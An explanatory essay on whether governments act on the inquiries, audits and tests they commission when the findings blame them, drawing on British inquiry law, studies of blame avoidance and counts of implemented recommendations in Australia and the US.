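# Do governments act on investigations that blame them?

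## What counts as a commissioned investigation, and when does it threaten its sponsor?

A commissioned investigation is any inquiry, audit, test or expert review done at the request of a sponsor, meaning the minister, department or leadership that orders the work, pays for it or receives the report. Governments commission them after disasters and scandals, and sometimes to learn how dangerous something is before anything goes wrong. Britain launched 63 public inquiries in the two decades from 2005, up from 41 in the two decades before, according to *Public inquiries* (McKee, Pannell and Norris, 2025), a study for the Institute for Government, a London think tank. A record 27 were under way in December 2025.

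The sponsor of an investigation is often the party best placed to act on the report, and may also be the party at fault. A minister who learns that her department ignored warnings for three years has the budget and authority to put things right, but also a strong reason to want the report forgotten. In Britain this conflict arises before an inquiry begins. *Written evidence from Dr Emma Ireton*, a submission to a committee of MPs by a specialist in inquiry law, points out that the minister decides whether to hold a public inquiry, even when it would investigate the minister's own department. Neither Parliament nor the courts can force the minister to hold one.

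### Five forms of investigation

Public inquiries are the best-known commissioned investigations. Stark and Yates, in *Public Inquiries and Policy Design*, define them as "temporary working groups created, mandated and made independent by governments" to find facts, hold people to account or draw lessons for policy. Australia's most powerful version is the royal commission. Most British inquiries now run under the *Inquiries Act 2005*, which gives the sponsor a part at every stage. The minister appoints the chair and any other members, writes the terms of reference after consulting the chair, pays the expenses and receives the report. Unless the chair has agreed to publish the report, the minister must do so in full, except for material that the law or the public interest requires the minister to withhold. While the bill was going through Parliament, an opposition spokesman, Jonathan Djanogly,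 proposed giving that job to the chair alone (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 26*, 2005), but section 25 of the Act still gives it to the minister by default. A minister can also set up an inquiry outside the Act, but its chair cannot compel witnesses and the Act's rule on publication does not apply.

A consultant's review is more private. The department hires a firm or a retired official under contract, receives the report (often in draft as well) and normally decides whether anyone else sees it, though freedom of information law may later require its release.

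Commissioned research works similarly, except that the researchers usually belong to a university or institute and may have negotiated the right to publish. For example, the Lampard Inquiry, which is examining mental health inpatient care, commissioned Ireton's publicly available briefing, *Framing, Implementing, and Monitoring Public Inquiry Recommendations* (2025).

In a government test, an agency measures a hazard itself or has a laboratory do so. The test might measure how a cladding panel burns, or what an AI model does when a user asks for help with a weapon. The agency picks the testers and pays them from its own budget. The results go to the agency first, without passing through an independent chair, and the agency generally decides what to release.

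Standing investigators are permanent bodies such as audit offices, coroners and accident boards. The state funds them and a public authority appoints the person in charge, but for a term of years rather than for a single case. They can usually open an investigation that no minister wanted, and they normally publish their own reports, which go to a parliament or the public as well as to the body under examination. Much of their work is therefore not commissioned, which makes them a useful comparison. The Dutch Safety Board, for example, handled the Netherlands' Covid-19 investigation, as McKee and colleagues note.

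### Findings and recommendations

A finding is a statement of what happened, what is dangerous or who was at fault. A recommendation is a proposed action, which the recipient is normally free to refuse. The Inquiries Act lists the two separately, and a minister can set terms of reference that call for findings only, though the panel may still add recommendations. Canada's Walkerton Inquiry, into an outbreak of E. coli from contaminated water in 2000, divided its work in roughly this way. In one part it established what had happened and assigned blame, and in the other it dealt with protecting the province's drinking water.

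Most of the threat to a sponsor lies in the findings. A British inquiry panel cannot rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability, but the Inquiries Act 2005 lets it state facts from which readers may infer liability. Recommendations concern future practice and can be mild. A minister can therefore accept a recommendation to "improve record-keeping" while disputing the finding that officials destroyed records, and a researcher who counts only recommendations will record that as a success.

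### Where the blame lands

An investigation threatens its sponsor most when it blames the minister who commissioned it for taking the decision or ignoring the advice. That minister's career may depend on how the public interprets the report.

Investigators probably more often fault the sponsor's department or programme. The minister may have done nothing wrong personally but has defended the programme in public, and the officials who would have to carry out the recommendations are the ones being criticised. Goodwin, Clarry and colleagues (2025) reviewed 57 research outputs in *What we do and do not know about public inquiries*. They describe independence as a trade-off in which a government gains distance from a scandal but gives up control over the findings, and they say the drawback is greatest when government departments are under investigation.

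Blame can also fall on a predecessor or rival, which a sponsor may welcome. Or it can fall on an outside party, such as a company or a rogue professional, and then the government can present itself as part of the solution. The British inquiry into Harold Shipman, a family doctor convicted of murdering 15 patients, led to changes in cremation rules, checks on doctors' fitness to practise, and doctors' access to drugs. The distinction between blaming an outsider and blaming the government is blurry, though, because an inquiry into an outsider tends to eventually examine whoever was supposed to supervise him.

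Reports also move between these categories while the investigators are still writing. Boris Johnson, as prime minister, announced the UK Covid-19 Inquiry in May 2021, when its obvious subject was his own government. By 25 March 2026, a Labour government was answering the inquiry's second report in Parliament. Its spokesperson listed several failures of "the Government at the time", including a slow response and unclear public health messages, then described changes the present government had already made (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Such turnover is common. McKee and colleagues count five prime ministers and seven secretaries of state at the sponsoring department during the seven years of the Grenfell Tower fire inquiry.

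A government that inherits an investigation from its predecessor has less to hide. But its ministers did not ask for the report and have their own spending plans. Many of the department's officials also stay in their jobs, so a report on the previous government's decisions can still be about people who brief the new ministers. Goodwin and colleagues list whether an inquiry reports to the government that set it up among the factors that affect implementation. It seems wrong to assume that a change of government always helps implementation or always hinders it.

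### What the sponsor owes in return

What a sponsor must do on receiving a report ranges from nothing at all to obedience, and the possibilities form a ladder.

British public inquiries impose the least obligation on the government that commissions them. The Inquiries Act 2005 does not require the government to respond to recommendations, explain a refusal or, as Ireton observes, even acknowledge the findings. By convention, the government replies within about six months. A minister who ignores the final report does not breach the Act, although a witness who ignores the chair's formal demand for documents without a reasonable excuse commits an offence and can go to prison. The House of Lords committee that reviewed the system in 2024 thought the lack of any obligation to act was the main reason inquiries fail, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Peers criticise failure to follow up on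 public inquiry recommendations*.

There is a respectable case for not requiring governments to implement an inquiry's recommendations. Ministers answer to voters and have to weigh competing claims on the budget, and an inquiry chair does neither. Parallel Parliament's *Government* (2025) records an MP's question in autumn 2025 about a legal duty to implement recommendations. The Cabinet Office minister Nick Thomas-Symonds replied that the government "determines which recommendations it accepts".

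The next level is a duty to reply, which sets a deadline but leaves the recipient free to refuse to act. In England and Wales, an organisation that receives a coroner's report on preventing future deaths has 56 days to respond. Since January 2025, the Chief Coroner has named those that fail to do so, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

A duty to publish the reply, with reasons for each refusal, ranks higher still. Lords committees asked in 2014 and 2024 for the government to publish its responses within three months, with reasons, though the 2024 committee preferred pressure from Parliament to a new statutory duty. The current arrangements are voluntary. The UK government has begun an online record, *Public inquiries recommendations and the government response*, with dashboards of recommendations, replies and progress. It has undertaken only to "consider" making such a record a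 legal requirement, in a statement quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

Departments supply the progress entries themselves. The fourth rung, outside checking, is meant to address this weakness by having someone other than the recipient of the recommendations check progress. The Northern Ireland Audit Office does this for the recommendations of an inquiry into a renewable heating subsidy, and reports publicly to the Northern Ireland Assembly.

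The strongest outcome is a binding remedy, an order that the recipient must obey unless a court overturns it. British public inquiries cannot issue one.

A report's influence does not always match its legal status. The Bichard Inquiry of 2004 had no statutory powers and took eight months, yet McKee and colleagues rank it among the UK's most impactful inquiries.

### What counts as action

Accepting a recommendation takes the least effort of any action a sponsor can take on it and is the easiest to count, but it is a poor guide to anything else the sponsor does. A Lords committee proposed in 2024 that ministers should have to explain themselves to Parliament when they ignore an official body's call for a public inquiry. The UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (2025) labels this proposal "ACCEPT", but leaves the matter to Parliament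 and promises guidance. Thirteen months later, a minister told the Lords that the handbook for inquiry practitioners would appear "in due course", according to an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Public Inquiries* (2026). Another proposal was that ministers should announce an inquiry and its chair separately. A document on the UK Parliament website shows that the government had once promised to legislate for this "when parliamentary time allows", but by 2025 the proposal was labelled "UNDER CONSIDERATION".

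Formal completion follows acceptance, when the recipient declares that it has implemented a recommendation. Accounts of whether it has done so can conflict. The law firm Kingsley Napley says the government accepted 19 of the 2014 Lords committee's 33 recommendations and implemented none of them, whereas the government's 2025 response marks at least two items from the same list "ALREADY IMPLEMENTED".

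A lasting change in practice requires more than that, because staff leave and budgets lapse. Reducing harm, which is presumably what the public wanted, requires more still and is very hard to demonstrate. According to UK Parliament's *Failing to follow up on public inquiry recommendations risks avoidable mistakes* (2024), witnesses told the Lords committee that patient deaths at Mid Staffordshire might have been less likely had the NHS carried out the recommendations of an earlier inquiry into the Bristol Royal Infirmary. That may well be right, but it can't be tested. Action can even backfire. Goodwin and colleagues cite research in which repeated inquiries into killings by people with mental health problems led social workers to practise defensively, to keep themselves out of the next inquiry. An inquiry can also have influence without its recommendations, as when campaigners use its findings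 to change the public argument. Stark and Yates stress this route, which a tally of completed recommendations would miss.

An implementation rate, the share of recommendations carried out, depends heavily on which of these meanings is used. In an invented case, an inquiry into a flood makes ten recommendations to a ministry, which rejects two and accepts eight. The ministry already has one of the eight in place when the report comes out. It later completes three, starts two without finishing them and never starts the other two. Three years later, one of the completed measures, a training course, has lost its funding.

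| What the counter measures | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Any action, as a share of those accepted | 6 of 8 | 75% |
| Any action, as a share of all | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Fully in place, whenever the work began | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Completed after the report | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Completed after the report and still running three years later | 2 of 10 | 20% |

The counts are correct but use different bases, and real figures differ in the same way. Ireton reports that independent monitors in Australia have sometimes brought implementation to 100 percent of accepted recommendations. A count for Britain's Thirlwall Inquiry instead included all of the more than 1,400 recommendations that earlier inquiries had made, and found that 302 had been adopted. Solicitors Journal's *Public inquiries why recommendations too often go unheeded* reports that participants in the Thirlwall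 Inquiry also disputed its table of past recommendations, arguing that the true record was considerably better.

Every rate in the table also gives each recommendation the same weight. Suppose the two recommendations the ministry rejected were to compensate the flooded families and to appoint an independent inspector of flood defences, and that only these two followed from the finding that the minister had cut the maintenance budget against advice. The ministry would then have acted on neither of the recommendations that concerned the minister's conduct, but it could still truthfully say that it had acted on three-quarters of the recommendations it accepted.

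## Why do governments order investigations that may blame them?

British ministers can refuse to hold a public inquiry, and most controversies do not lead to one. But ministers sometimes ask a judge to examine what they or their officials did. They may do so to manage blame, to learn what went wrong, or because public pressure leaves them little choice. A minister may well have all three reasons at once, so researchers disagree mainly about which one matters most.

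### Managing blame

The blame-avoidance account starts from the political scientist Kent Weaver's 1986 argument that voters who lose from a policy are more likely to notice and act on it than those who gain, so politicians put more effort into avoiding blame than into claiming credit. *If They Get It Right* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2006) lists ways earlier writers thought an inquiry might help a minister under attack. Announcing one looks decisive, takes the dispute out of everyday politics, and implies that the minister shares the public's concern and so can't be one of the culprits. The inquiry also gives public anger time to subside, and by the time the report arrives, an election may have passed or the minister may have moved to another job. It can also hold off a parliamentary committee or a criminal investigation, because of conventions about which body investigates first.

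An inquiry lets a minister avoid answering questions without denying anything. The minister could instead deny everything, but Kuipers and Brändström, in *Accountability and Blame Avoidance After Crises*, call denial the most common strategy for avoiding blame and the least effective.

A government is easiest to suspect of delaying when it orders an inquiry into a question that someone has already answered. In January 2025 the British government announced an independent commission on how to fix social care, which the Dilnot Commission had examined in 2010–11. New Statesman (2025) pointed out that the government was at the same time refusing a request for a new inquiry into child sexual abuse, on the grounds that an earlier one had reported in 2022.

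In a 2008 study cited by Goodwin and colleagues, Stutz questioned how a government could bury an issue by ordering an inquiry whose hearings lead the news. Canadian Lawyer's *Commissions of inquiry are here to stay* reports that hearings in Canada are often televised and that most inquiries receive detailed coverage.

Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2007), in *Scything the grass*, tested the claim that ministers use inquiries to kick a problem "into the long grass". He took 40 British events from 1984 to 2003, 18 of which led to a public inquiry, and counted newspaper articles about each over the following eight weeks. Coverage faded no faster when there was an inquiry. His early analysis had suggested that it did, but this was a selection effect, because ministers tend to appoint inquiries into the biggest stories, which lose the most coverage in the first few weeks anyway. When he chose comparison events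 that had also started with heavy coverage, the difference was no longer statistically significant. He suspects politicians and journalists who talk about the long grass are making the same mistake.

This is decent evidence against the simplest version of the claim. But 18 inquiries is a small sample, and eight weeks is a short part of a process that usually takes years. A government could still benefit from the quiet period before hearings begin.

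### Learning

Stark and Yates treat inquiries as tools for designing policy that can help the officials who do that work. An inquiry can make a reform possible that had seemed impossible, or win support for it among groups that rarely cooperate. It can also supply evidence about what caused a problem and which measures might solve it, and recommend detailed changes to how government makes policy. Stark and Yates reject the idea that an inquiry is the government's marionette, which they think underrates how complicated policymaking has become. They also point out that an inquiry is freer than a department in some ways, since its staff usually have successful careers elsewhere and no permanent organisation to protect.

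Goodwin and colleagues report that Resodihardjo (2006) challenged the view that governments use inquiries mainly to manage crises. She showed that some inquiries redefined the problem, shaped public debate and prompted reform. This could require a strong chair, a broad reading of the terms of reference, innovative procedures, and political and financial conditions that favoured reform.

However, this evidence shows much more about what inquiries achieve than about why ministers order them. A minister may commission an inquiry to get through a brief political crisis and still get a useful reform out of it three years later. A minister who mainly wanted to learn could choose a strong chair and write broad terms of reference at the outset, so that nobody had to stretch them. Inquiries may also not be an especially good way to learn. Walshe, whose work Goodwin and colleagues also review, found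 that inquiry reports rarely refer to research on organisational failure and therefore often repeat the conclusions of earlier reports.

### Giving in to pressure

The remaining explanation is that ministers order an inquiry because refusing would harm them more, and then they lose control of it. Boin, 't Hart and McConnell (2008) write in *Conclusions: the politics of crisis exploitation* that a crisis gives opponents and reformers a chance to redefine the issue and attack the people in office. Goodwin and colleagues list growing public concern, lobbying by patient groups and media scrutiny among the causes of inquiries. They also cite research by Thomas and Cooper, who argue that the decision depends on whether the public can relate to the victims, how visible the failings are and whether anyone's behaviour looks blameworthy.

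But ministers can often withstand this pressure. Britain never held a public inquiry into the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, despite repeated calls for one. Of the 18 inquiries in Sulitzeanu-Kenan's 2007 study, only five followed calls for an inquiry, and in eight cases the government appointed the inquiry within a day of the event. Ministers in those eight cases may have been responding to pressure they expected. Still, most of the 18 inquiries don't appear to have been forced on ministers after a long fight.

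### Which crises get an inquiry?

Most research on inquiries can't settle this disagreement. The works that Goodwin and colleagues reviewed come from fields as different as law, health and management science, which have integrated little of one another's work. Researchers have mostly studied inquiries by reading their reports, and Goodwin and colleagues found only two studies of the priorities of people involved in one. They also found that little is known about inquiries without statutory powers, or about how inquiries bring about change. Stark and Yates complain that many scholars write about a single inquiry and then stop studying the subject. The main limitation is that a history of one inquiry can't explain why ministers refused to hold others.

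Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2010), in *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame*, addressed that last problem by including issues that did not lead to an inquiry. He identified 620 of them in British broadsheet newspapers from 1984 to 2003 and compared a random selection with issues that did lead to one. Inquiries followed only 6.6 percent of all the issues, so he corrected his statistical model for their rarity. Coders recorded how close the blame came to the government, with private individuals, companies and local authorities in the most remote category. The analysis also accounted for media coverage, the government's popularity, the election calendar, who was prime minister and whether the government had already refused an inquiry into the same issue.

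He found that short-term blame avoidance, media coverage and the government's popularity strongly influenced the decision. This counts against learning as the main motive, because a minister who only wanted lessons would have no reason to care about the opinion polls. The finding is less helpful for separating blame management from public pressure. Both explanations predict that media coverage will matter, because heavy coverage makes an inquiry more useful for deflecting blame and makes refusing one more politically damaging. The data also end before the Inquiries Act 2005, and ministers may decide differently under the current law.

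### Does the public believe the report?

If an inquiry is meant to protect a minister, people have to believe it when it clears the government. Few people will believe a minister who clears their own department, but more might believe a judge. The political scientist Gavin Drewry made this argument in 1975, and others now call it "borrowed authority". It may explain why serving or retired judges chaired about two-thirds of the notable British inquiries between 1990 and 2005.

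When a government appoints a judge to investigate it, the judge's independence makes an exoneration believable but should, in theory, also make criticism dangerous. Roy Hattersley, a former deputy leader of the Labour Party, wrote in 2000 that serious people take little notice when politicians abuse each other, but that a high court judge who exposed the government as rotten would do lasting damage.

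Sulitzeanu-Kenan's 2006 study tested these ideas in two online experiments with 474 UK citizens, whom he randomly assigned to six groups. Everyone read a mock newspaper article about a fictional arthritis drug, Nerpo, that the Department of Health had approved and then been slow to withdraw. He based Nerpo on Opren, a real drug that came off the British market in 1982 after 83 deaths.

In the first experiment, one group read only the story, while the other also learned that the minister had appointed a senior judge to investigate every aspect of the affair. The two groups held the minister equally responsible, so the announcement by itself did not reduce blame.

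In the second experiment, four groups read an assessment of the department's conduct. Two groups read a favourable assessment, attributed to either a judge's inquiry or a speech by the minister. The other two read a critical assessment, attributed to either a judge's inquiry or a speech by the leader of the opposition. The wording within each pair was the same. Participants rated how biased the assessment was, and Sulitzeanu-Kenan reversed these ratings to produce a credibility score out of ten.

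| Source of the assessment | Clears the department | Criticises the department |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's inquiry | 4.13 | 6.22 |
| Politician's speech | 3.85 | 3.77 |

People found a judge's criticism much more credible than a politician's, but found a judge's exoneration hardly more credible than the minister's own speech, so only half of the expected trade-off appeared. Sulitzeanu-Kenan calls this "conditional credibility" because people judged the inquiry by whether they accepted its conclusion.

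The criticism was also less dangerous than Hattersley had feared. Average blame was 7.69 among people who read a critical assessment and 6.97 among those who read a favourable one. People found the judge more credible than the politician, but who delivered the assessment made no significant difference to how much they blamed the government.

These results come from one invented scandal and may not apply to others. Participants thought the critical assessments were more accurate than the favourable ones, and Sulitzeanu-Kenan accepts that a story in which the government looked less guilty might have produced different results. The timing may also have mattered. He ran the experiments in July 2004, six months after Lord Hutton, a senior judge, published a report that largely cleared Tony Blair's government over its treatment of David Kelly, a government scientist who had died the previous year.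 In a YouGov poll immediately after the report, 55 percent of people called it a whitewash. Some participants probably still had Hutton in mind when they read about a judge clearing a department.

Sulitzeanu-Kenan instead treats the Hutton case as support for his finding. Commentators praised the judge's independence while they expected him to criticise the government, then ridiculed him when he didn't. Both readings could be right, because a public that had just watched one judge clear the government might be slower to believe the next judge.

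Ministers may take the risk because they overestimate how much a favourable report will help them. Sulitzeanu-Kenan also suggests, more speculatively, that an inquiry works as a bargain. Opponents, victims and journalists agree to wait because they expect an authoritative report that will prove them right, and the government gains time whether or not the report does so. His later review, *Blame Avoidance and Crisis Inquiries* (2020), fits this idea. It concludes that an inquiry's independence gives it legitimacy during the investigation but matters very little once people can judge the findings for themselves. If so, independence helps a sponsor most before the report comes out. The bargain remains untested, though, and the 2007 study found no sign that newspapers waited during the first eight weeks.

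### What the sponsor controls at the start

The Spectator Australia's *Why Sunak fears the Covid inquiry* (2023) reports a former Labour spin doctor's advice to governments considering a public inquiry. The first rule was not to hold one. A government stupid enough to hold one anyway, the spin doctor said, should deny it independence and powers, decide on the conclusion it wants, write the remit to match and choose a chair who understands what is expected. The government makes these decisions before the first witness appears, though it can also put pressure on the draft report later.

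The simplest way for a minister to control an inquiry is to act quickly and settle its form before opponents have worked out what to demand. The 18 appointments in the 2007 study came on average less than four days after the event. A long process also helps the minister, because by the time the inquiry reports, other bodies may have dealt with many of the problems, or the public may have forgotten them.

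The sponsor also decides what legal powers the investigators will have. From 1921 to 2005, the most powerful form of British inquiry was a tribunal under a 1921 Act, and governments set up only 24 of them. An inquiry without statutory powers relies on voluntary cooperation and can do more of its work in private. That secrecy can damage confidence in the result, as it did with the inquiry into the Iraq war. Even in a statutory inquiry, ministers can restrict access to evidence. But Goodwin and colleagues note that governments have often had to convert non-statutory inquiries into statutory ones.

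The budget probably gives ministers less control over an inquiry. Under the Inquiries Act, the minister can refuse to fund work outside the terms of reference. But Stark and Yates describe inquiries as well funded, and a public argument about money would draw attention to the work the minister refused to fund.

The choice of chair matters more. Walshe argues that the chair's character and preferences fundamentally shape an inquiry's direction, and that reports never question this influence. A sponsor can therefore influence an inquiry without giving any instructions, by picking a chair who is cautious or takes a narrow view of the job. But the press now examines each appointment closely, and some chairs have stepped down after hostile coverage.

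Terms of reference may be a government's strongest control over an inquiry, because they can keep out an awkward question however independent the chair is. *Stories of Crises, Causes, and Culprits* points out that the wording of these terms can exclude particular subjects and people. An inquiry's framing can have a similar effect. For example, a series of inquiries into British football disasters concentrated on "hooliganism", which drew attention away from crowd safety.

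The Hutton Inquiry shows how narrow terms of reference can protect leaders. In July 2003 the government asked Lord Hutton to investigate the circumstances of the death of David Kelly, a government weapons expert. Hutton could examine how the Ministry of Defence had treated Kelly, and he also dealt with claims of political pressure over a government dossier on Iraq's weapons, but the decision to invade Iraq was outside his terms. After the report came out, much of the public argument concerned those terms and how narrowly Hutton had interpreted them. In a YouGov poll, 54 percent of people supported a judicial inquiry into the war itself and 32 percent opposed one.

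## How often are recommendations carried out, and does blaming the sponsor lower the odds?

Once a report is public, the sponsor can no longer change the findings, but it still decides which recommendations to carry out. In the main studies that track recommendations, governments fully carried out roughly 30 to 55 percent. None was designed to test whether blaming the sponsor lowers the odds, and the results of the best study don't fit the simplest version of that idea.

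### Six Australian inquiries

The most thorough count is in *A return to the classics* (Stark, Punter and Zarrabi, 2022). In a three-year project, they followed 444 recommendations from six Australian federal inquiries that reported between 2003 and 2015. They included every royal commission since 2000 that the government had had time to act on, except one that made no recommendations. They replaced it with an inquiry into a horse flu outbreak, which ran under a different law but worked like a royal commission.

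For each recommendation, the researchers searched official documents for evidence of action and contacted the agencies responsible. They waited at least five years after each report before assessing it. They also interviewed 48 people about what the inquiries had achieved. They mostly chose outsiders, such as lawyers, union representatives and academics, because they worried that public servants would unconsciously overrate their own success.

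Governments had carried out 201 of the recommendations (45 percent) at least in part, including 166 (37 percent) in full.

| Inquiry | Carried out, at least in part | Rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equine influenza | 38 of 38 | 100% | Better biosecurity, in a small policy area |
| Oil-for-food (a wheat exporter's dealings with Iraq) | 5 of 5 | 100% | Two new laws, neither of which changed much |
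| HIH (the collapse of an insurance company) | 36 of 61 | 59% | Some changes in how large companies are audited and regulated |
| Building and construction | 80 of 212 | 38% | Significant, including a new regulator for the industry |
| Trade unions | 30 of 79 | 38% | No interviewee would confirm that it drove significant change |
| Home insulation | 12 of 49 | 24% | No interviewee would claim a substantive effect |

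The overall figure of 45 percent depends heavily on the building commission, which made almost half of the recommendations. The unweighted average of the six rates is 60 percent.

The rates are also a poor guide to impact. The building and trade union inquiries both have rates of 38 percent, but interviewees thought only the building inquiry had mattered much. The oil-for-food inquiry's 100 percent rate is based on just five recommendations.

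### How recommendations disappear

Ministers accepted all six reports and publicly began work on each, but governments only partly implemented four of them. Stark and colleagues describe two ways in which recommendations from those four were later dropped.

The researchers use the term "reframing" for rewriting a recommendation in the official response so that it requires less. The home insulation commission investigated a federal scheme to insulate houses, during which four young workers died. Its report had no numbered list of recommendations, which made reframing easy. The researchers extracted 49 from the text, but the government's response listed only six "action points" and described them as complete or moving towards completion. Two matched recommendations in the report, and one, compensation for the families of the dead, did not. The government had changed the other three so much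 that the researchers struggled to connect them to the report. The response left out a proposal to consider a new law against defrauding government assistance schemes. The government could therefore present its response as nearly finished when it had acted on 12 of the 49 recommendations.

The government's response to the building commission was vaguer. It answered 142 recommendations with the same sentence, saying that a forthcoming bill reflected its response. Only 43 of those recommendations became law.

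Offloading, the other mechanism, means accepting a recommendation but passing it to a body with no duty to act on it. The government did this with 29 of the HIH commission's 61 recommendations. The federal insurance regulator carried out most of its share, but state governments, the stock exchange and the accounting standards bodies neglected theirs. The official response had recorded many of these recommendations as accepted and implemented when the government had only handed them over.

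Neither mechanism proves that ministers meant to bury anything. In a federal system, for example, the national government has to pass some recommendations to the states because it lacks the authority to carry them out.

Political scientists usually explain shelved reports by the "mobilisation of bias", the idea that people in power use their control of organisations to keep unwelcome issues off the agenda. *Left on the shelf* (Stark, 2020) tested this explanation against inquiries in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, and found more mundane causes. Some recommendations didn't account for how difficult it is to transfer a policy from one setting to another. Governments sent others to a further review that was supposed to turn them into workable plans. Others reached local services that lacked the capacity to carry them out.

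The further-review problem also affected the home insulation report. The government referred 33 of the report's 49 recommendations, all about reforming the federal public service, to Peter Shergold, a former head of that service. Shergold expanded the agenda well beyond what the commission had proposed, and later gave this as one reason the government did not carry out much of his report either.

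The 2022 study gives politics more weight than the 2020 study did, but it keeps the non-political explanations too. Stark told a House of Lords committee that recommendations can "simply wither on the vine" without any scheming by ministers, because public bodies are busy and have other objectives (Statutory Inquiries Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024)). If most unimplemented recommendations lapse this way, a low implementation rate is weak evidence that a sponsor is protecting itself, because recommendations that blame nobody would lapse too.

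### Why other counts give different rates

A larger Australian review had more encouraging results. A royal commission on child sexual abuse in institutions hired the non-profit Parenting Research Centre to find out what had become of earlier inquiries' recommendations. The resulting report, *Implementation of recommendations arising from previous inquiries* (2015), covers 288 recommendations from 67 inquiries. The researchers rated 48 percent as fully implemented, 16 percent as partly implemented and 21 percent as not implemented. They could not determine what had happened to 14 percent.

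The political scientist Jordan Tama built a database of temporary US commissions on national security. *What Makes Commissions Successful* (Tama and Kirchhoff 2019) summarises the results for all 55 such commissions between 1981 and 2009. It separates crisis commissions, which follow a disaster or attack, from agenda commissions, which a government sets up to develop new policy.

| Source | What it counted | Time allowed | In full | In full or in part |
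|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stark and colleagues | All recommendations from six inquiries | At least 5 years | 37% | 45% |
| Parenting Research Centre | Selected recommendations from 67 inquiries | Under 1 year to about 20 years | 48% | 65% |
| Tama and Kirchhoff, crisis commissions | The most prominent recommendations | 2 years | 56% | 71% |
| Tama and Kirchhoff, agenda commissions | The most prominent recommendations | 2 years | 31% | 48% |

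The table doesn't show that American governments listen to crisis commissions more than Australian governments listen to royal commissions, because the two sets of recommendations may not be comparable. Tama counted only the recommendations each report stressed most, which may be carried out more often than minor ones because more people are watching. Senior staff at the child abuse commission chose the 288 recommendations in the Australian review, and the researchers couldn't get a detailed account of how.

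The studies also treat missing evidence differently. When Stark and colleagues found no sign of action, they counted the recommendation as shelved. The Parenting Research Centre counted 41 such cases separately, and excluding them would raise its rate of full implementation from 48 to 56 percent. Its evidence came from the governments under review, which gave no answer or an unclear one about more than a quarter of the recommendations. Some of the differences between states may therefore reflect how governments reported their progress. Tasmania had one of the lowest rates, at 29 percent, but the researchers could not determine the status of nearly a third of its recommendations.

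The share of recommendations carried out also depends on when it is counted. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which the US Congress set up to improve the country's cyber defences, published 82 recommendations in March 2020. According to FDD's *Recipe for Success* (2025), a memo from a Washington think tank, the government had implemented 22 percent of them within a year, 58 percent after two years (including partial implementation), and about three-quarters after five. The think tank houses the project that continues the commission's work, so it has some interest in a high score. Even allowing for that, a count taken after one year is still likely to be much lower than one taken after five.

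Governments tend to count finished and unfinished work together when they announce progress. In August 2024 New Zealand's government closed its coordinated response to the royal commission on the 2019 Christchurch mosque attacks. It said 36 of the 44 recommendations had been implemented or were "being integrated" into existing work, according to 1News' *Govt concluding formal response to March 15 Royal Commission* (2024). That is 82 percent, but the figure doesn't separate completed recommendations from those still being integrated.

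### Testing the effect of blame

None of these studies sorted recommendations by whether they blamed the sponsor. The Parenting Research Centre sorted them by type and subject. Tama (2011), in *The Impact of National Security Commissions*, tested whether commissions had more influence if they followed a crisis, came from the executive branch, had a narrow mandate or had more expertise, but none of his hypotheses concerned blame. According to FDD's summary of his results, following a crisis and coming from the executive branch seem to have mattered most.

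The six Australian inquiries allow a rough test because it is fairly clear whom each one blamed. In the table below, "Coalition" means the conservative alliance of the Liberal and National parties, whose main opponent is the Labor Party.

| Main target of blame | Inquiry | Government that received the report | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A federal service under the previous government | Equine influenza | Labor | 100% |
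| The previous government's programme | Home insulation | Coalition | 24% |
| A company | Oil-for-food | Coalition | 100% |
| A company | HIH | Coalition | 59% |
| Trade unions | Building and construction | Coalition | 38% |
| Trade unions | Trade unions | Coalition | 38% |

The three inquiries that suited the Coalition best had the lowest implementation rates of the six. Two of them examined unions, which are allied with Labor, and the other examined a Labor government's programme. Governments carried out 122 of the 340 recommendations from these three inquiries (36 percent), compared with 79 of 104 (76 percent) from the other three. This is the opposite of what we would expect if governments acted on reports that hurt their rivals and neglected reports that hurt themselves.

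One possible reason is that a government that orders an inquiry into its rivals mainly wants the findings. By the time Tony Abbott, the Coalition prime minister, presented the home insulation report to Parliament (Chua 2014), the Coalition had its hearings and an official report on Labor's failures, and most of the recommendations offered it little but more work. In an opinion piece, *The Royal Commission into the Home Insulation Program*, Menadue writes that the issue was politicised from the beginning and that the inquiry was one of the few promises Abbott kept. This explanation is speculative, and the union inquiries also depended on new legislation, which is harder to secure than a change in departmental procedure.

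The equine influenza inquiry faulted federal officials in the quarantine service, and the government still carried out everything it recommended. Its proposals were modest and specific to horse quarantine, and an independent monitor checked progress. The HIH report criticised the federal insurance regulator, yet the regulator acted on most of the recommendations it received, while less heavily criticised bodies ignored theirs. These cases weaken one possible defence of the threat theory, which is that federal officials may have resisted the home insulation report because it threatened them. Two-thirds of that report's recommendations concerned the federal public service, and many of the officials who had worked under Labor now worked for the Coalition.

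None of the six inquiries mainly blamed a minister in the government that received the report, so they provide no evidence about the case in which a sponsor has the most to lose. For a question about whom an inquiry blamed, the effective sample is also closer to six than to 444, the number of recommendations. Recommendations in the same report go to the same ministers, depend on the same budget and get the same publicity, so they tend to succeed or fail together.

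Tama's figures also don't fit the theory that criticism is the main obstacle to adoption. Governments adopted 56 percent of crisis commissions' key recommendations in full, compared with 31 percent for agenda commissions, even though crisis commissions often have to investigate what went wrong and so are presumably more likely to criticise the government. But a crisis also puts governments under pressure to act, which could easily hide a smaller effect of blame.

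Individual American cases give mixed evidence. *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (Tama 2011) describes how President Lyndon Johnson set up the Kerner Commission after the 1967 Detroit riots. Its report embarrassed him by implying that his social programmes weren't working, and it produced no significant change in policy. But a commission's sharp criticism of American policy after the 1983 bombing of a US Marine barracks in Beirut hastened President Reagan's decision to withdraw. President George W. Bush at first opposed the 9/11 Commission's plan to reorganise the intelligence agencies, but it had strong public support and became law in 2004.

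The Iraq Study Group is a more useful case because two presidents dealt with the same report. In 2006 it recommended moving American troops from combat to training, withdrawing them gradually and negotiating with Iran and Syria. Bush, who had started the war, rejected the main proposals. Barack Obama adopted them as a senator and followed them as president. The case helps test the threat theory because the recommendations stayed the same while the president they reflected badly on left office. But the war had also changed by then, and the two men disagreed about much more than who was to blame for it.

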